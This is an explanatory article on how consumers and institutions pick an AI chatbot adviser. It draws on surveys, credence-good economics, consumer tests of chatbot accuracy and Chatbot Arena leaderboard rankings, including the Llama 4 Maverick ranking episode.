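# How People and Institutions Choose Which AI Model to Trust for Advice

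## What choosing an AI adviser involves

An AI adviser is an AI system that someone uses for advice on a decision that matters to them, such as whether to see a doctor about a rash, whether to fix a mortgage rate, or how to answer a landlord's letter. Most AI advisers are chatbots, programs that reply in ordinary language to questions on almost any subject. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in 2022. Several other companies offer similar products, which differ in how often they are right, so anyone who wants advice has to choose one, deliberately or not. Judging them by their answers requires knowledge that most people seeking advice don't have.

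In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults by the non-partisan Pew Research Center, in which 49% said they use a chatbot and about a quarter said they use one daily. The figure for August 2024 was 33%, though Pew worded the question differently then. One adult in five gets medical advice from a chatbot, one in five gets diet and fitness information, and one in ten gets emotional support or advice. Among people with jobs, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work. Pew's published list of uses doesn't include money or law. ChatGPT is the most widely used, by 44% of adults, or roughly nine in ten chatbot users. Google's Gemini follows at 24%, Microsoft's Copilot at 17% and Meta AI at 14%, and many people use more than one.

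Estimates of how many people use AI for health depend on the question asked. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey that listed eight reasons for using chatbots for health, and 34% of adults picked at least one. A quarter use chatbots to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) cites a February poll by KFF, a health policy organisation, in which about three in ten respondents had sought health information from AI in the past year.

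People who get health information from chatbots do not seem to choose them mainly for their accuracy. Pew Research Center's *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* reports that in an October 2025 survey, 48% of these users called the information highly convenient and only 18% called it highly accurate. But Pew's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) found that 45% of non-users gave distrust of the information as a major reason for not using chatbots.

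### Selection and reliance

Selection is the choice of which adviser to consult, made before seeing any particular answer. Reliance is how far a person follows the advice. Selection does not determine reliance, since someone may pick the most accurate product on the market and then overrule it whenever its advice is unwelcome, or pick a poor one and follow all its advice. Experiments on automation bias (following a machine's wrong advice when one's own check would have caught the error) are about reliance.

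The word "trust" covers both, which makes it ambiguous. People's stated trust is also a poor predictor of what they do. In an experiment on health questions, *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), 42% of the participants who received bad advice complained about its quality, yet between 40% and 78% of that group shifted their opinion towards it. Stated trust correlated only weakly with acceptance of the advice.

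### The model and the product

People choosing an AI adviser nearly always choose a product, which is the app or service built around a model. The model is the trained system itself. The EU's AI Act draws much the same distinction in a recital, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, which says that models are essential components of AI systems but not systems on their own, since they still need further parts such as a user interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes counting the trained parameters and the architecture as the model and the interface as part of the surrounding system. The paper argues that vagueness about this boundary makes it hard to work out which company has which legal obligations.

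The practical difficulty for someone choosing an adviser is that a company can change the model behind a product without renaming the product. In *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*, Moon (2026) reported on 8 October that OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6 across ChatGPT. What users had learned about an earlier model's reliability did not necessarily apply to the new one. Two products can also run the same model but give different advice, because only one searches the web or because the companies give the model different standing instructions.

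### Why advice is a credence good

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge them. A buyer can judge a search good, such as a chair, before paying, and an experience good, such as a restaurant meal, after using it. With a credence good, the buyer cannot judge the quality well even after using it. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, trace the category to a 1973 paper by Michael Darby and Edi Karni, whose standard example was repair work. A customer whose car runs again knows the fault is gone, but not whether the car needed a new engine or a small adjustment. Informed buyers seem to get different treatment. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study which found that the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations.

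The credence-goods model fits AI advice well, but not exactly. Research on credence goods is mostly about fraud, such as a mechanic selling an unneeded engine. With a chatbot, the more common worry is competence. Dulleck and Kerschbamer mention in a footnote that experts may differ in their ability to diagnose and that customers may not be able to tell, but they set the problem aside as less specific to credence goods. It is the main problem for AI advisers, and the company selling the adviser may not know how reliable it is on a given user's question either.

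*Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) tested whether people can judge an algorithm by using it. Its 1,263 participants estimated the number of dots in a picture over 16 rounds, with an algorithm's estimate to help. The pictures had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the time allowed. The algorithm sampled only the edges of each picture, where the dots were sparse, so its estimates were much too low. Participants could not verify its quality. *Advised by an Algorithm* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2025), a later version of the paper, reports that explaining the method made people follow the algorithm less but did not improve their guesses. Showing them the true number after each round did improve their guesses.

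People seldom learn the correct answer after taking real-world advice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) lists the reasons. Feedback on financial, dietary or career advice arrives late, and it is hard to separate the effect of the advice from other causes. A job application can fail because of the covering letter the chatbot drafted or because the firm had already picked someone. On many personal matters, people never find out whether the advice was right. Luck also affects how they judge an adviser. Someone who keeps their shares on a chatbot's advice and sees the market rise will probably credit the chatbot, and someone who gets the same advice before a crash will blame it. Even a clear result is weak evidence of an adviser's quality. If an adviser is equally likely to be one that is right 85% of the time or one that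 is right 70% of the time, a single correct answer raises the chance that it is the better one from 50% to about 55%.

Jones and colleagues also measured what happens without feedback. They had a language model argue for assigned answers to reasoning questions in five conversations. In the first four, the model was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. The experiment that randomly assigned whether participants got feedback had 420 students, some of whom read static hints instead of conversing with the model. On the last question, the model always argued against an answer that the student had got right and felt sure of. Among students who conversed with the model and learned the correct answer each time, 67% gave way if the model had been right before, and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be chance.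 The exact rates may not generalize, because the students were psychology undergraduates and had only five conversations. But the result suggests that, without feedback, using an adviser for a while is a poor way to find out whether one picked the right one. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) concludes that consumers in credence markets generally cannot discipline experts by choosing the good ones.

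### How much the choice is worth

Take a person who gets a certain kind of question right 60% of the time alone, and who follows an adviser 80% of the time. Their final accuracy is

0.8 × (the adviser's accuracy) + 0.2 × 0.6

A person might follow an AI adviser on 80% of decisions and use their own judgment, which is right 60% of the time, on the rest. If the adviser is right 85% of the time, the person decides correctly 80% of the time (0.68 + 0.12). If the adviser is right 70% of the time, the person decides correctly 68% of the time (0.56 + 0.12). Choosing the better adviser therefore yields twelve more correct decisions in every hundred. Following the weaker adviser every time would only raise the person's accuracy from 68% to 70%. An adviser that is right less than 60% of the time leaves this person worse off than having no adviser.

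The sum assumes that whether a person follows the advice doesn't depend on whether the advice is right or whether their own answer would have been. People who can spot some errors do better. Jones and colleagues found that in the opening conversations of their first two experiments, before the model had a track record, it persuaded 84% of the participants it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 57% when it argued for a falsehood. The table's second row uses those rates only as an illustration. The first three rows assume that a person who rejects the advice is right 60% of the time.

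| How the person treats the advice | Adviser right 85% of the time | Adviser right 70% of the time | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 80% of it, right or wrong | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Follows 84% of right advice and 57% of wrong advice | 83% | 73% | 10 points |
| Follows all right advice and rejects all wrong advice | 94% | 88% | 6 points |
| As in the row above, but is right alone only 30% of the time where the adviser errs | 89.5% | 79% | 10.5 points |

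Spotting errors narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because a person who rejects bad advice still has to find the right answer. The last row covers the likely case in which the adviser's mistakes fall on hard questions. There is also reason to think the first row is close to the truth when people are unsure, which is when they mostly ask for advice. In those two experiments, the final question was one the participant felt unsure about, and the model was about as persuasive for false answers as for true ones.

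An adviser can help with this by signalling its own doubts, provided that it has good calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statement is right. Suppose the 70% adviser is in fact right 95% of the time on half the questions and 45% on the other half, and marks which are which. A person who follows it on the first half and falls back on their own 60% on the second ends at 77.5%, nearly level with someone following the 85% adviser indiscriminately. (Calibration alone is not enough. An adviser that attached "70% sure" to every answer could be perfectly calibrated and no help at all in sorting them.)

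### The signals people can go by

*AI as a Credence Good* (2026) points out that people can usually see a model's price, interface and speed, but often can't judge its reliability or the consequences of its errors, even after using it. So they rely on a visible signal and hope it indicates quality. Whether it does depends on conditions that differ from signal to signal.

A brand indicates quality if the company loses customers when its advice is bad. That requires customers to find out that the advice was bad, which they struggle to do. The reputation would also have to hold across subjects, so that a product people like for drafting emails also gives good advice about drug interactions.

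Price can signal quality if sellers of good AI systems can charge a price that sellers of poor ones cannot. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) model a market where this fails because both charge the same price. Buyers who cannot tell the systems apart will pay only for average quality. As poor systems multiply, the amount buyers will pay falls below the cost of supplying a good system, and the sellers of good systems leave. Economists call this a "market for lemons", after bad used cars. Erlei and colleagues assume the matching prices rather than derive them, so their model shows how price can fail as a signal, not that it has. For price to be a useful signal, a more expensive subscription would also have to provide more accurate answers rather than just a larger number of them.

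A default is the model or product a person gets without choosing. It is informative if whoever set it compared the alternatives on accuracy for users with similar questions, and put accuracy ahead of their own commercial interest. An employer might do this, but a phone maker with its own chatbot has a commercial reason to make that chatbot the default.

Rankings depend on more conditions. The test questions have to resemble the user's, the people or programs scoring the answers have to know which are correct, and developers must not have tuned their models to the test. The product also has to use the same model that was ranked. The value of a personal recommendation depends on whether the recommender could check the AI's answers. A pharmacist who has tried a chatbot on drug interactions can tell whether it was right, but a friend who simply found it helpful is passing on the same impression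 the user would have formed alone.

The manner of an answer (its fluency, confidence, detail and warmth) would be a good signal if it changed when the answer was wrong, but the evidence is discouraging. On the final question of the random-assignment experiment, where the model was always wrong, Jones and colleagues found that conversation persuaded 42% of participants, compared with 17% for a bare statement of the same answer. Across their experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

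A track record of how often a model's past answers turned out to be correct comes closest to measuring how reliable its advice is. The record has to cover the current model and similar questions, include all failures, and be long enough that luck has little effect on the result.

Certification asks the buyer to trust a tester instead. The tester has to be independent, examine what matters in use, and reject some applicants. Even then, the chance that a system with a badge is good depends on how many of the systems on sale are poor. In the market that Erlei and colleagues set up, every good system earns a badge for high accuracy, and so does one in three poor systems, because it does well on the test but badly elsewhere. A system without the badge is therefore certainly poor, and Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system with it is good. If three out of ten systems are poor, eight carry the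 badge and seven of those are good. If six are poor, six carry the badge and four of those are good. If nine are poor, four carry the badge and only one of those is good.

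## Consumers in Britain and the United States: brand, price and habit

In September 2025 the British consumer organisation Which? surveyed 4,189 UK adults about the AI tools they use to search for information and advice, and put 40 consumer questions to six of those tools. The results allow a rare comparison between people's reasons for choosing a tool and the quality of its answers.

### The reasons people give

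Which?'s *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* found that 47% of adults had searched with ChatGPT, 22% with Gemini, 21% with Copilot and 18% with Meta AI. For every tool, the most common reason users gave for taking it up was that it was free. Other reasons varied by product. Among ChatGPT users, 46% took it up because it was well known and 37% out of curiosity, while 34% of Copilot users had already used it at work. Defaults mattered more for Gemini and Meta AI, with 27% and 26% of their users saying the tool was the default option in an app they were using. Quality of results was not a top reason for any tool. The share of users who named it ranged from 19% for Meta AI to 29% for DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, with ChatGPT at 28%.

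All the main chatbots have a free version, so price does little to help people choose between them, but it helps explain why people ask a chatbot when they could pay a professional. Among people who use AI to search, Which? found that 19% often or always use it as a substitute for a healthcare professional, 17% for a financial one and 13% for a legal one. For those aged 18 to 34, the figures were 30%, 28% and 22%. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) reports a later survey by Uswitch, a British price-comparison service, in which 43% said the attraction was getting answers faster than an appointment and 41% cited the saving on professional fees. Among UK adults, 18% had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion.

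Which? used a tick-box list to ask people why they started using a tool, so its results don't show why they stayed. Someone may try ChatGPT because they have heard of it and keep using it because the answers seem good. But few people compare tools to see whether another is better. Among ChatGPT's users, 37% used no other AI search tool, compared with about one in ten users of Gemini, Copilot or Meta AI. Only 23% of all AI search users often or always checked one AI tool's results against another's. Many also doubt they can judge the answers. In a survey of 1,500 British and American chatbot users by the security company F-Secure (2026), 42% said they sometimes felt uncertain because they couldn't tell whether a response was accurate.

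### Use and test scores

Which? chose test questions on money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Its experts, including staff from its money and legal helplines, marked each answer for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and "ethical responsibility", which mostly meant clear warnings and advice to see a professional where appropriate. Which? combined the marks into a score out of 100. A tool could lose marks on a correct answer by leaving out a warning, so a score of 64% does not mean that 64% of the answers were right.

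Perplexity, a search-based chatbot that few people in Britain used, scored highest at 71%, while ChatGPT, the most widely used tool, came second to last.

| Tool | UK adults who had searched with it | Its users who trust it a fair amount or a lot | Test score, September 2025 | Score on money questions, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 47% | 70–72% | 64% | 60% |
| Gemini | 22% | 70–72% | 69% | 68% |
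| Copilot | 21% | 70–72% | 68% | 66% |
| Meta AI | 18% | 60% | 55% | not tested |
| Perplexity | under 18% | – | 71% | 60% |
| Google AI Overviews | – | – | 70% | 63% |

Users trusted Meta AI least, and it also scored lowest on the test. They trusted the other three popular tools almost equally, although those tools' scores were four or five points apart.

One question contained a deliberate mistake. The researchers asked how to invest "my £25k annual Isa allowance", but the annual limit for an Isa, a British tax-free savings account, was £20,000. Which?'s Andrew Laughlin reports in *Can you trust AI?* that ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it, and the last two also suggested what to do with the other £5,000. People who need advice often bring false beliefs to it, so this is a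 fair test of an adviser. Someone who believes the limit is £25,000 would see nothing wrong with an answer that assumes the same. The overall scores would have been a poor guide to this question, since Copilot scored 13 points higher than Meta AI overall but missed the mistake that Meta AI corrected.

Brand name was an unreliable guide to the quality of advice, even within one company. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, did better than its Gemini chatbot on legal and health questions but worse on money and consumer rights. When asked about slow broadband, the Overview, unlike Gemini, wrongly said that customers could leave any contract without penalty. This is true only for providers that have signed a voluntary code.

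The scores are too rough to support a fine ranking. If, for illustration, individual answers typically scored about 20 points above or below a tool's average, an average over 40 questions would have a standard error of about 3 points. The difference between two tools would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, or somewhat less in practice because the tools faced the same questions. The 7-point gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity could therefore be luck, though the 16-point gap between Meta AI and Perplexity probably isn't. Google's Overviews appeared for only 28 of the 40 questions, so Which? scaled their score to match. The total of 228 answers also implies that Which? scored only one answer per question from each tool, and chatbots do not always give the same answer twice. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes putting the same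 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The answers to many of its 22 questions were accurate, but in a handful of cases a chatbot's answers were clearly inconsistent.

Which? ran a narrower test in 2026, with 15 personal finance questions and the free versions of five tools. Gemini led with 68%, and Perplexity tied with ChatGPT for last place on 60%. A consumer who had chosen Perplexity because it won in 2025 would have been using one of the two weakest tools for money questions a year later. The change of subject, new models or chance may explain some of Perplexity's fall. Its score of 47% for ethical responsibility also pulled it down, and without that criterion it would have finished just ahead of ChatGPT, by 63% to 62%. On accuracy alone the two tied for last at 58%.

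Google objected that 15 queries were not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that its own tests with ChatGPT's search feature switched on gave different results. Both are reasonable objections to using the test to rank the tools. The companies have also replaced models since the first test, when ChatGPT's default was GPT-5, so neither set of scores shows which tool is best now. The 2025 figures do support the more limited conclusion that ChatGPT did not become popular by giving the best answers. Its answers were not the best on this test, and most of its users gave other reasons for taking it up.

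### Trust and use in the United States

American evidence on how people choose is more favourable. In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026 and concluded that trust "is earned through use rather than reputation". If so, people might start with a famous product and later move to a better one. Zou works for Profound, an AI marketing company with a commercial interest in this market but no obvious stake in which chatbot wins.

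Respondents named the assistant they mainly used for each of six kinds of task. ChatGPT was the primary assistant, the one a person used for most of their tasks, for 58% of users. Gemini was primary for 25%, Claude (made by the American company Anthropic) for 7% and Copilot for 4%. Nearly everyone had heard of both ChatGPT and Gemini, and 86% had used ChatGPT in the past month against 77% for Gemini, so lack of exposure can't explain ChatGPT's lead. Most people had tried both and settled on ChatGPT, whether because they found it better or because they had got used to it.

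On trust, however, 59% of respondents who ranked both Claude and ChatGPT placed Claude higher, as did 66% of those who ranked both Claude and Gemini. Zou also found that 76% of Claude's users put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but did not use it. That 35-point gap was the largest for any product and is the main evidence for the idea that trust is earned.

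Claude's gap is larger than ChatGPT's because people who don't use Claude rate it lower, not because its own users rate it higher. ChatGPT was in the top three for 54% of non-users and, with a gap of 24 points, about 78% of its own users, which is slightly more than the figure for Claude's users. Many of the people who don't use Claude may know little more than its name.

People may also start using a product because they already trust it. Zou acknowledges that the survey cannot rule this out, and the published figures show that it could easily account for the whole gap. About 79% of respondents had heard of Claude and 34% had used it in the past month, so about 43% of those who knew of it were users.

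| Of 1,000 people who have heard of Claude | Use it | Don't use it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put it in their top three for trust | 327 | 234 | 561 |
| Don't | 103 | 336 | 439 |
| Total | 430 | 570 | 1,000 |

In this table, 58% of the people who trust Claude use it (327 of 561), compared with 23% of those who don't (103 of 439). If everyone had formed their opinion before using Claude, use had changed nobody's mind, and those who trusted it had been two and a half times as likely to take it up, the survey would still have found that 76% of users and 41% of non-users trust it. A ratio of that size is quite believable, since people have little reason to try a product they distrust when a familiar one is free. Probably trust leads to use and use also builds trust, but a survey taken at one moment can't separate the two effects.

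People who stop using a product complicate this further. Someone who tried Claude in January, disliked it and stopped would count as a non-user in June. Their low opinion would widen the gap, making it look as though use had raised trust when it had lowered theirs. Surveys by the pollster YouGov partly deal with this by asking both current and former users how satisfied they are. Claude came first in Britain, with a net score of 56.2 against 46.5 for Gemini, according to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*, and in the United States, with 59.3 against ChatGPT's 53.5, according to Insurance Business' *The AI model insurers keep signing deals with*. But these are still the opinions of people who chose to try the product. Another American survey, of 2,711 people, produced a different order, with scores out of 100 of 76 for Gemini, 74 for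 Copilot and 73 for both ChatGPT and Claude (SlashGear, 2026).

The head-to-head rankings have a similar weakness. The paper describes the people included as users of both ChatGPT and Claude, but also as people who ranked both. If only people who ranked both were included, the comparison excludes anyone who left Claude out of their ranking, which would bias the results in Claude's favor. If it includes users of both, it covers people who already had ChatGPT and went looking for something else.

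The people in the sample are probably also keener than most AI users to try new software. Zou recruited through Prolific, an online panel whose members take part in studies for money, and weighted the results by age and education to resemble the AI-using public, but this weighting cannot correct for that keenness. In the sample, 34% had used Claude in the past month. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that 6% of American adults said in February that they ever use Claude. That is about 12% of chatbot users, since Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults use chatbots. Growth between February and June may explain some of the difference, but Epoch AI, a research group, found only 3% to 4% of adults using Claude in a given week in March and April.

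Zou's paper introduces trust as which company people expect to handle their information responsibly, so a person could rank a product first for trust because of its privacy and still doubt its answers. Even if use does raise trust, it may not raise it more for accurate products. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues described earlier, students who never learned the right answers were about as willing to follow a model that had always been wrong as one that had always been right.

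Programming provides the best sign in Zou's data that people sometimes choose on quality. Claude was the primary assistant for 33% of coding tasks, close behind ChatGPT's 39% and far above Claude's 7% share overall. Users can run code to see whether it works, but they can't check an opinion on a tenancy dispute that way. Quality should influence choice more where people can check it, and these figures are consistent with that. They are only suggestive, because Zou did not measure code quality, and a company can also win programmers by aiming its product and marketing at them.

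#### What people will pay for

In a pricing experiment in the same survey, each respondent made six choices between two imaginary subscription plans, or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether staff might read conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou estimated how much each feature changed the chance of someone picking a plan, then divided that by the effect of an extra dollar a month. The extra dollar lowered the chance by about one percentage point, and a promise of no human review raised it by about 11.6 points, so the promise was worth roughly $11 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97. Respondents gave price as the main reason for 38% of their choices.

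The plans did not differ in accuracy, so the experiment can't show what people would pay for better advice. The result on sponsored content is still relevant to advice, because a sponsor may want to influence it. When the task was sensitive, people would pay more to avoid human readers, but no more than usual to avoid sponsored answers. They seem to have treated sponsorship as a fixed annoyance rather than as something that might bias the advice when the stakes were high.

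### Heavy users, word of mouth and loyalty

For *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed 388 chatbot users in late 2025, mostly through technology forums on Reddit and professional networks. Four in five used a chatbot daily, and software developers were the largest group. This was a convenience sample, made up of whoever saw the survey and chose to answer, and most of the comparisons between products are based on the 237 people in its second wave.

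Answer quality mattered more to these heavy users than to respondents in the Which? survey. On a scale from 1 to 5, Claude's users rated its importance in their decision to adopt the model at 3.80 on average, just below suitability for work tasks at 3.84. ChatGPT's users rated it at 3.55 and put interface design first, at 4.06. Some of the difference from Which? comes from how the questions were asked. People who rate nine factors one at a time can call all of them important, whereas people ticking reasons on a list tend to pick the few that come to mind. The order of the factors is therefore more informative than the scores, and even these heavy users of ChatGPT ranked several factors above answer quality.

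Word of mouth was the strongest reason for using DeepSeek, with an average rating of 4.02, and Claude's users rated it 3.71. A developer who recommends DeepSeek for programming has probably seen its code run, but that recommendation is much less useful to someone asking about a pension. Users' own ratings suggest that both products are better at some tasks than others. DeepSeek averaged 3.80 for technical tasks but 2.98 for business and professional use, and Claude averaged 4.00 for technical tasks but 3.37 for help with communication. Friends who recommend Claude as the best model usually don't say which subject it is best at. The averages are rough because only 41 people rated DeepSeek and about 45 rated Claude.

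Awan and colleagues found the largest difference between ChatGPT users who had started with it and those who had used another chatbot first. The first group rated their satisfaction at 4.16 out of 5, and the second, which had only 39 people, rated theirs at 2.82. They suggest anchoring, in which a first experience sets the standard for later ones. Selection could produce much the same result, because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it, so their low ratings would be missing, and people who started elsewhere may already have a favourite and keep ChatGPT as a spare. The gap between the two groups was 1.34 points, while average satisfaction with ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek differed by 0.02. An enthusiastic recommendation may therefore depend more on which chatbot the person used first than on how the products compare.

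Paying for a subscription made little difference to satisfaction. ChatGPT's paying users averaged 3.87 and its free users 3.72, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The two American-led surveys report different levels of loyalty, mostly because they define it differently. Awan and colleagues found that 82% of respondents had used two or more chatbots in the past six months, and they describe the products as interchangeable utilities that are very easy to switch between. Zou reports that only about 43% of users rely on more than one, but also found that four in five had tried a second assistant, which is close to Awan's figure. The 43% are those who named different primary assistants for at least two kinds of task. This is a much stricter test, and it excludes anyone who uses AI for a single purpose. The samples also differ, since a technology forum attracts people who enjoy comparing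 chatbots.

Both can be right, because opening a second chatbot is free, but changing one's main chatbot means giving up a habit and, as Zou notes, past conversations and saved preferences. Awan and colleagues' own figures fit this. Of ChatGPT's users, 72% had started with it and 56% had used it for more than 18 months. Having several products helps someone seeking good advice only if they compare the answers or know which product suits which question, and the Which? survey suggests that regular comparison is uncommon.

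### What people believe about the brands

Websites often ask their readers which chatbot they prefer, and the winner varies by site. The results are better evidence of who reads the site than of which chatbot to use. Walker (2026) reports in *Survey says the gulf between ChatGPT and Gemini is wider than ever* that Gemini took 71.5% of more than 2,000 votes at Android Authority, where one reader praised how well it worked with their Samsung phone. In Android Central's *We asked what AI chatbot you prefer to use*, Copilot won with 61% of more than 1,600 responses. Harvey (2026) reports in *Claude Beat ChatGPT 2-to-1 in Reader Poll (Here's Why)* that Claude won with 46% among readers of The Neuron, an AI newsletter.

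Polls designed to represent the public show that many people know little about AI brands. In spring 2026, the polling company Morning Consult asked Americans whether they trusted each brand to do the right thing, and 47% had no opinion of Gemini, 44% of OpenAI and 73% of Anthropic (Nick Laughlin, *The AI Trust Report*, 2026). Among people who don't use AI, the share without an opinion was about 20 points higher for any given brand, which suggests that beginners often know a brand only by name.

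Survey answers also depend on whether people are asked about a product or the company that makes it. In the same report, ChatGPT had a net trust score of 18 in the United States (the share who trust it minus the share who distrust it), while the figures for OpenAI, which makes it, work out at 9. Trust has fallen as use has grown. Chatbot use reached 49% of Americans in April 2026, up from 31% two years before, while average net trust across ten AI brands fell from about 12 in October 2025 to 8.5. Only Gemini made a substantial gain over the year, rising six points. In Britain, ChatGPT's net trust was 11, up almost five points.

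YouGov's *U.S. AI brand rankings 2026* (2026) scores each tool by subtracting the share of AI users who think it gives inaccurate information from the share who think it gives accurate information. ChatGPT led with 30.3, followed by Gemini with 25.3. Claude scored 14.4, about the same as Apple's voice assistant Siri at 14.2. Familiarity explains much of the gaps between these scores, because people who have never heard of a product can't call it accurate. Only 59% of respondents knew of Claude, and among them its score was 24.3. The same adjustment for ChatGPT, which 94% knew, raises its score only to about 32. Differences in awareness account for about half of ChatGPT's 16-point lead over Claude.

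British users hardly distinguish the brands on accuracy. In YouGov's *UK AI brand rankings 2026* (2026), ChatGPT scored 7.3, Gemini 5.6 and Copilot 3.6. The gaps were wider when YouGov asked whether each tool had a positive effect on how people work, think or feel: ChatGPT scored 19.0, Copilot 10.1 and Gemini 8.1. People can tell whether a tool has been useful to them more easily than whether it was right. Between March and July, the share of British AI users who liked Gemini best rose from 7.0% to 11.4%, during a large Google advertising campaign. YouGov does not attribute the rise to the campaign, and the March sample may have been as small as about 100 people.

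British users rated ChatGPT the most accurate of the tools, but in the Which? money test of the same year it tied for the lowest accuracy score among the five tools tested. The test's fifteen money questions are a small basis for judging a general-purpose chatbot, though most users have never checked that many answers themselves.

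## Chatbot Arena: choosing by public ranking

Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from anonymous AI models and vote for the better one. It uses the votes to rank the models on a public leaderboard. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. In *$100M in eight months*, its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 82 million votes in total and over 10 million visitors a month. Anyone who looks up which model is best is likely to come across this ranking, or a news story about it, eventually.

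### How votes become scores

A visitor types a question, two models answer it side by side, and the visitor picks one answer or calls a tie without knowing which models wrote them. Hiding the names keeps brand out of the vote. A plain count of wins would be unfair to models that met strong opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also ranks sports players. It gives each model a score and assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. Arena then finds the scores that make the actual votes most probable. A tie counts as half a win for each side. On Arena's scale, the expected win rate of the higher-scoring model is

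1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Small gaps on this scale mean little. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly Chinese report on the ranking, listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first on 7 September 2026 with 1507 points and the seventh-placed model with 1494. With a 13-point gap, voters would prefer the leader to the seventh-placed model about 52 times in a hundred, since 1/(1 + 10^(−13/400)) is 0.519.

The models on the 23 November list, also from IT之家, were just as close. The last column shows the formula's result for the gap between each model and the leader.

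| Place | Model | Score | Margin of error | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 1527 | ±10 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 1520 | ±5 | 51% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 1506 | ±6 | 53% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 1501 | ±4 | 54% |
| 22 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 1488 | ±4 | 56% |
| 30 | GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 1482 | ±5 | 56% |

Even the model in 30th place would win about 44% of comparisons against the leader. The top two are too close to separate because the gap between them is smaller than the margin of error on the leader's score. A higher price did not guarantee a higher rank. Google charged developers $10 for a million tokens (word fragments) of output from the leading model, while Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5, by then in sixth place.

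New models can also drop quickly. Qwen 3.8 Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, entered the list in fifth place on 3 August with 1496 points, and IT之家 called its performance outstanding. Five weeks later it had fallen 17 places to 22nd, with 1480 points. A 16-point drop lowers the expected win rate against a given opponent by only about two percentage points.

### What a vote measures

A vote records which answer a visitor liked better. Arena doesn't require voters to know the subject or check facts, and probably few do. Since advice is a credence good, most voters won't know which answer is correct.

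If voters could tell which answers were right, always preferred a right answer to a wrong one, and called a tie whenever both models were right or both were wrong, a model's win rate would be 50% plus half its lead in accuracy. A model that is right 85% of the time would then have a win rate of 57.5% against one that is right 70% of the time. On Arena's scale that is a gap of about 52 points, more than the gap between first and 30th place in November. A 13-point gap would mean a difference in accuracy of under four percentage points.

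Real votes set no such limit, because they also reward things other than correctness. If only one vote in five depended on correctness, and the less accurate adviser won the other four-fifths by 52 to 48 because of its style, the two would tie despite a 15-point difference in accuracy. Two models with nearly equal scores may therefore be equally accurate, or one may be much more accurate than the other.

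Quality may influence votes more when voters can see whether an answer works, as Zou's coding figures suggested. Arena has a separate list for front-end development, where models build web pages. In November, the first-place model on that list led the tenth by 81 points, which gave it an expected win rate of 61% against that model. The same gap on the general list was 26 points. However, the gap may be wider for front-end development because the models differ more at this kind of work.

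The rankings also vary by subject. Claude Fable 5.2 came first on the front-end list but seventh on the general one. Arena's general questions are not a typical sample of what people want advice about. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that the site's users lean towards software developers, and that a released sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A high general rank is therefore weak evidence that a model gives good advice on pensions or tenancy law.

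### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the launch announcement, which gave a score of 1417 on Arena for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it was not the model Meta had released. Even people who follow new models closely overlooked the wording. In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, Willison reported the second place as Maverick's own and then added a correction.

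Arena then tested the released version of Maverick, the version that people who chose it for its second place would have got. Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that it came 32nd, below rivals that had been available for some time, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

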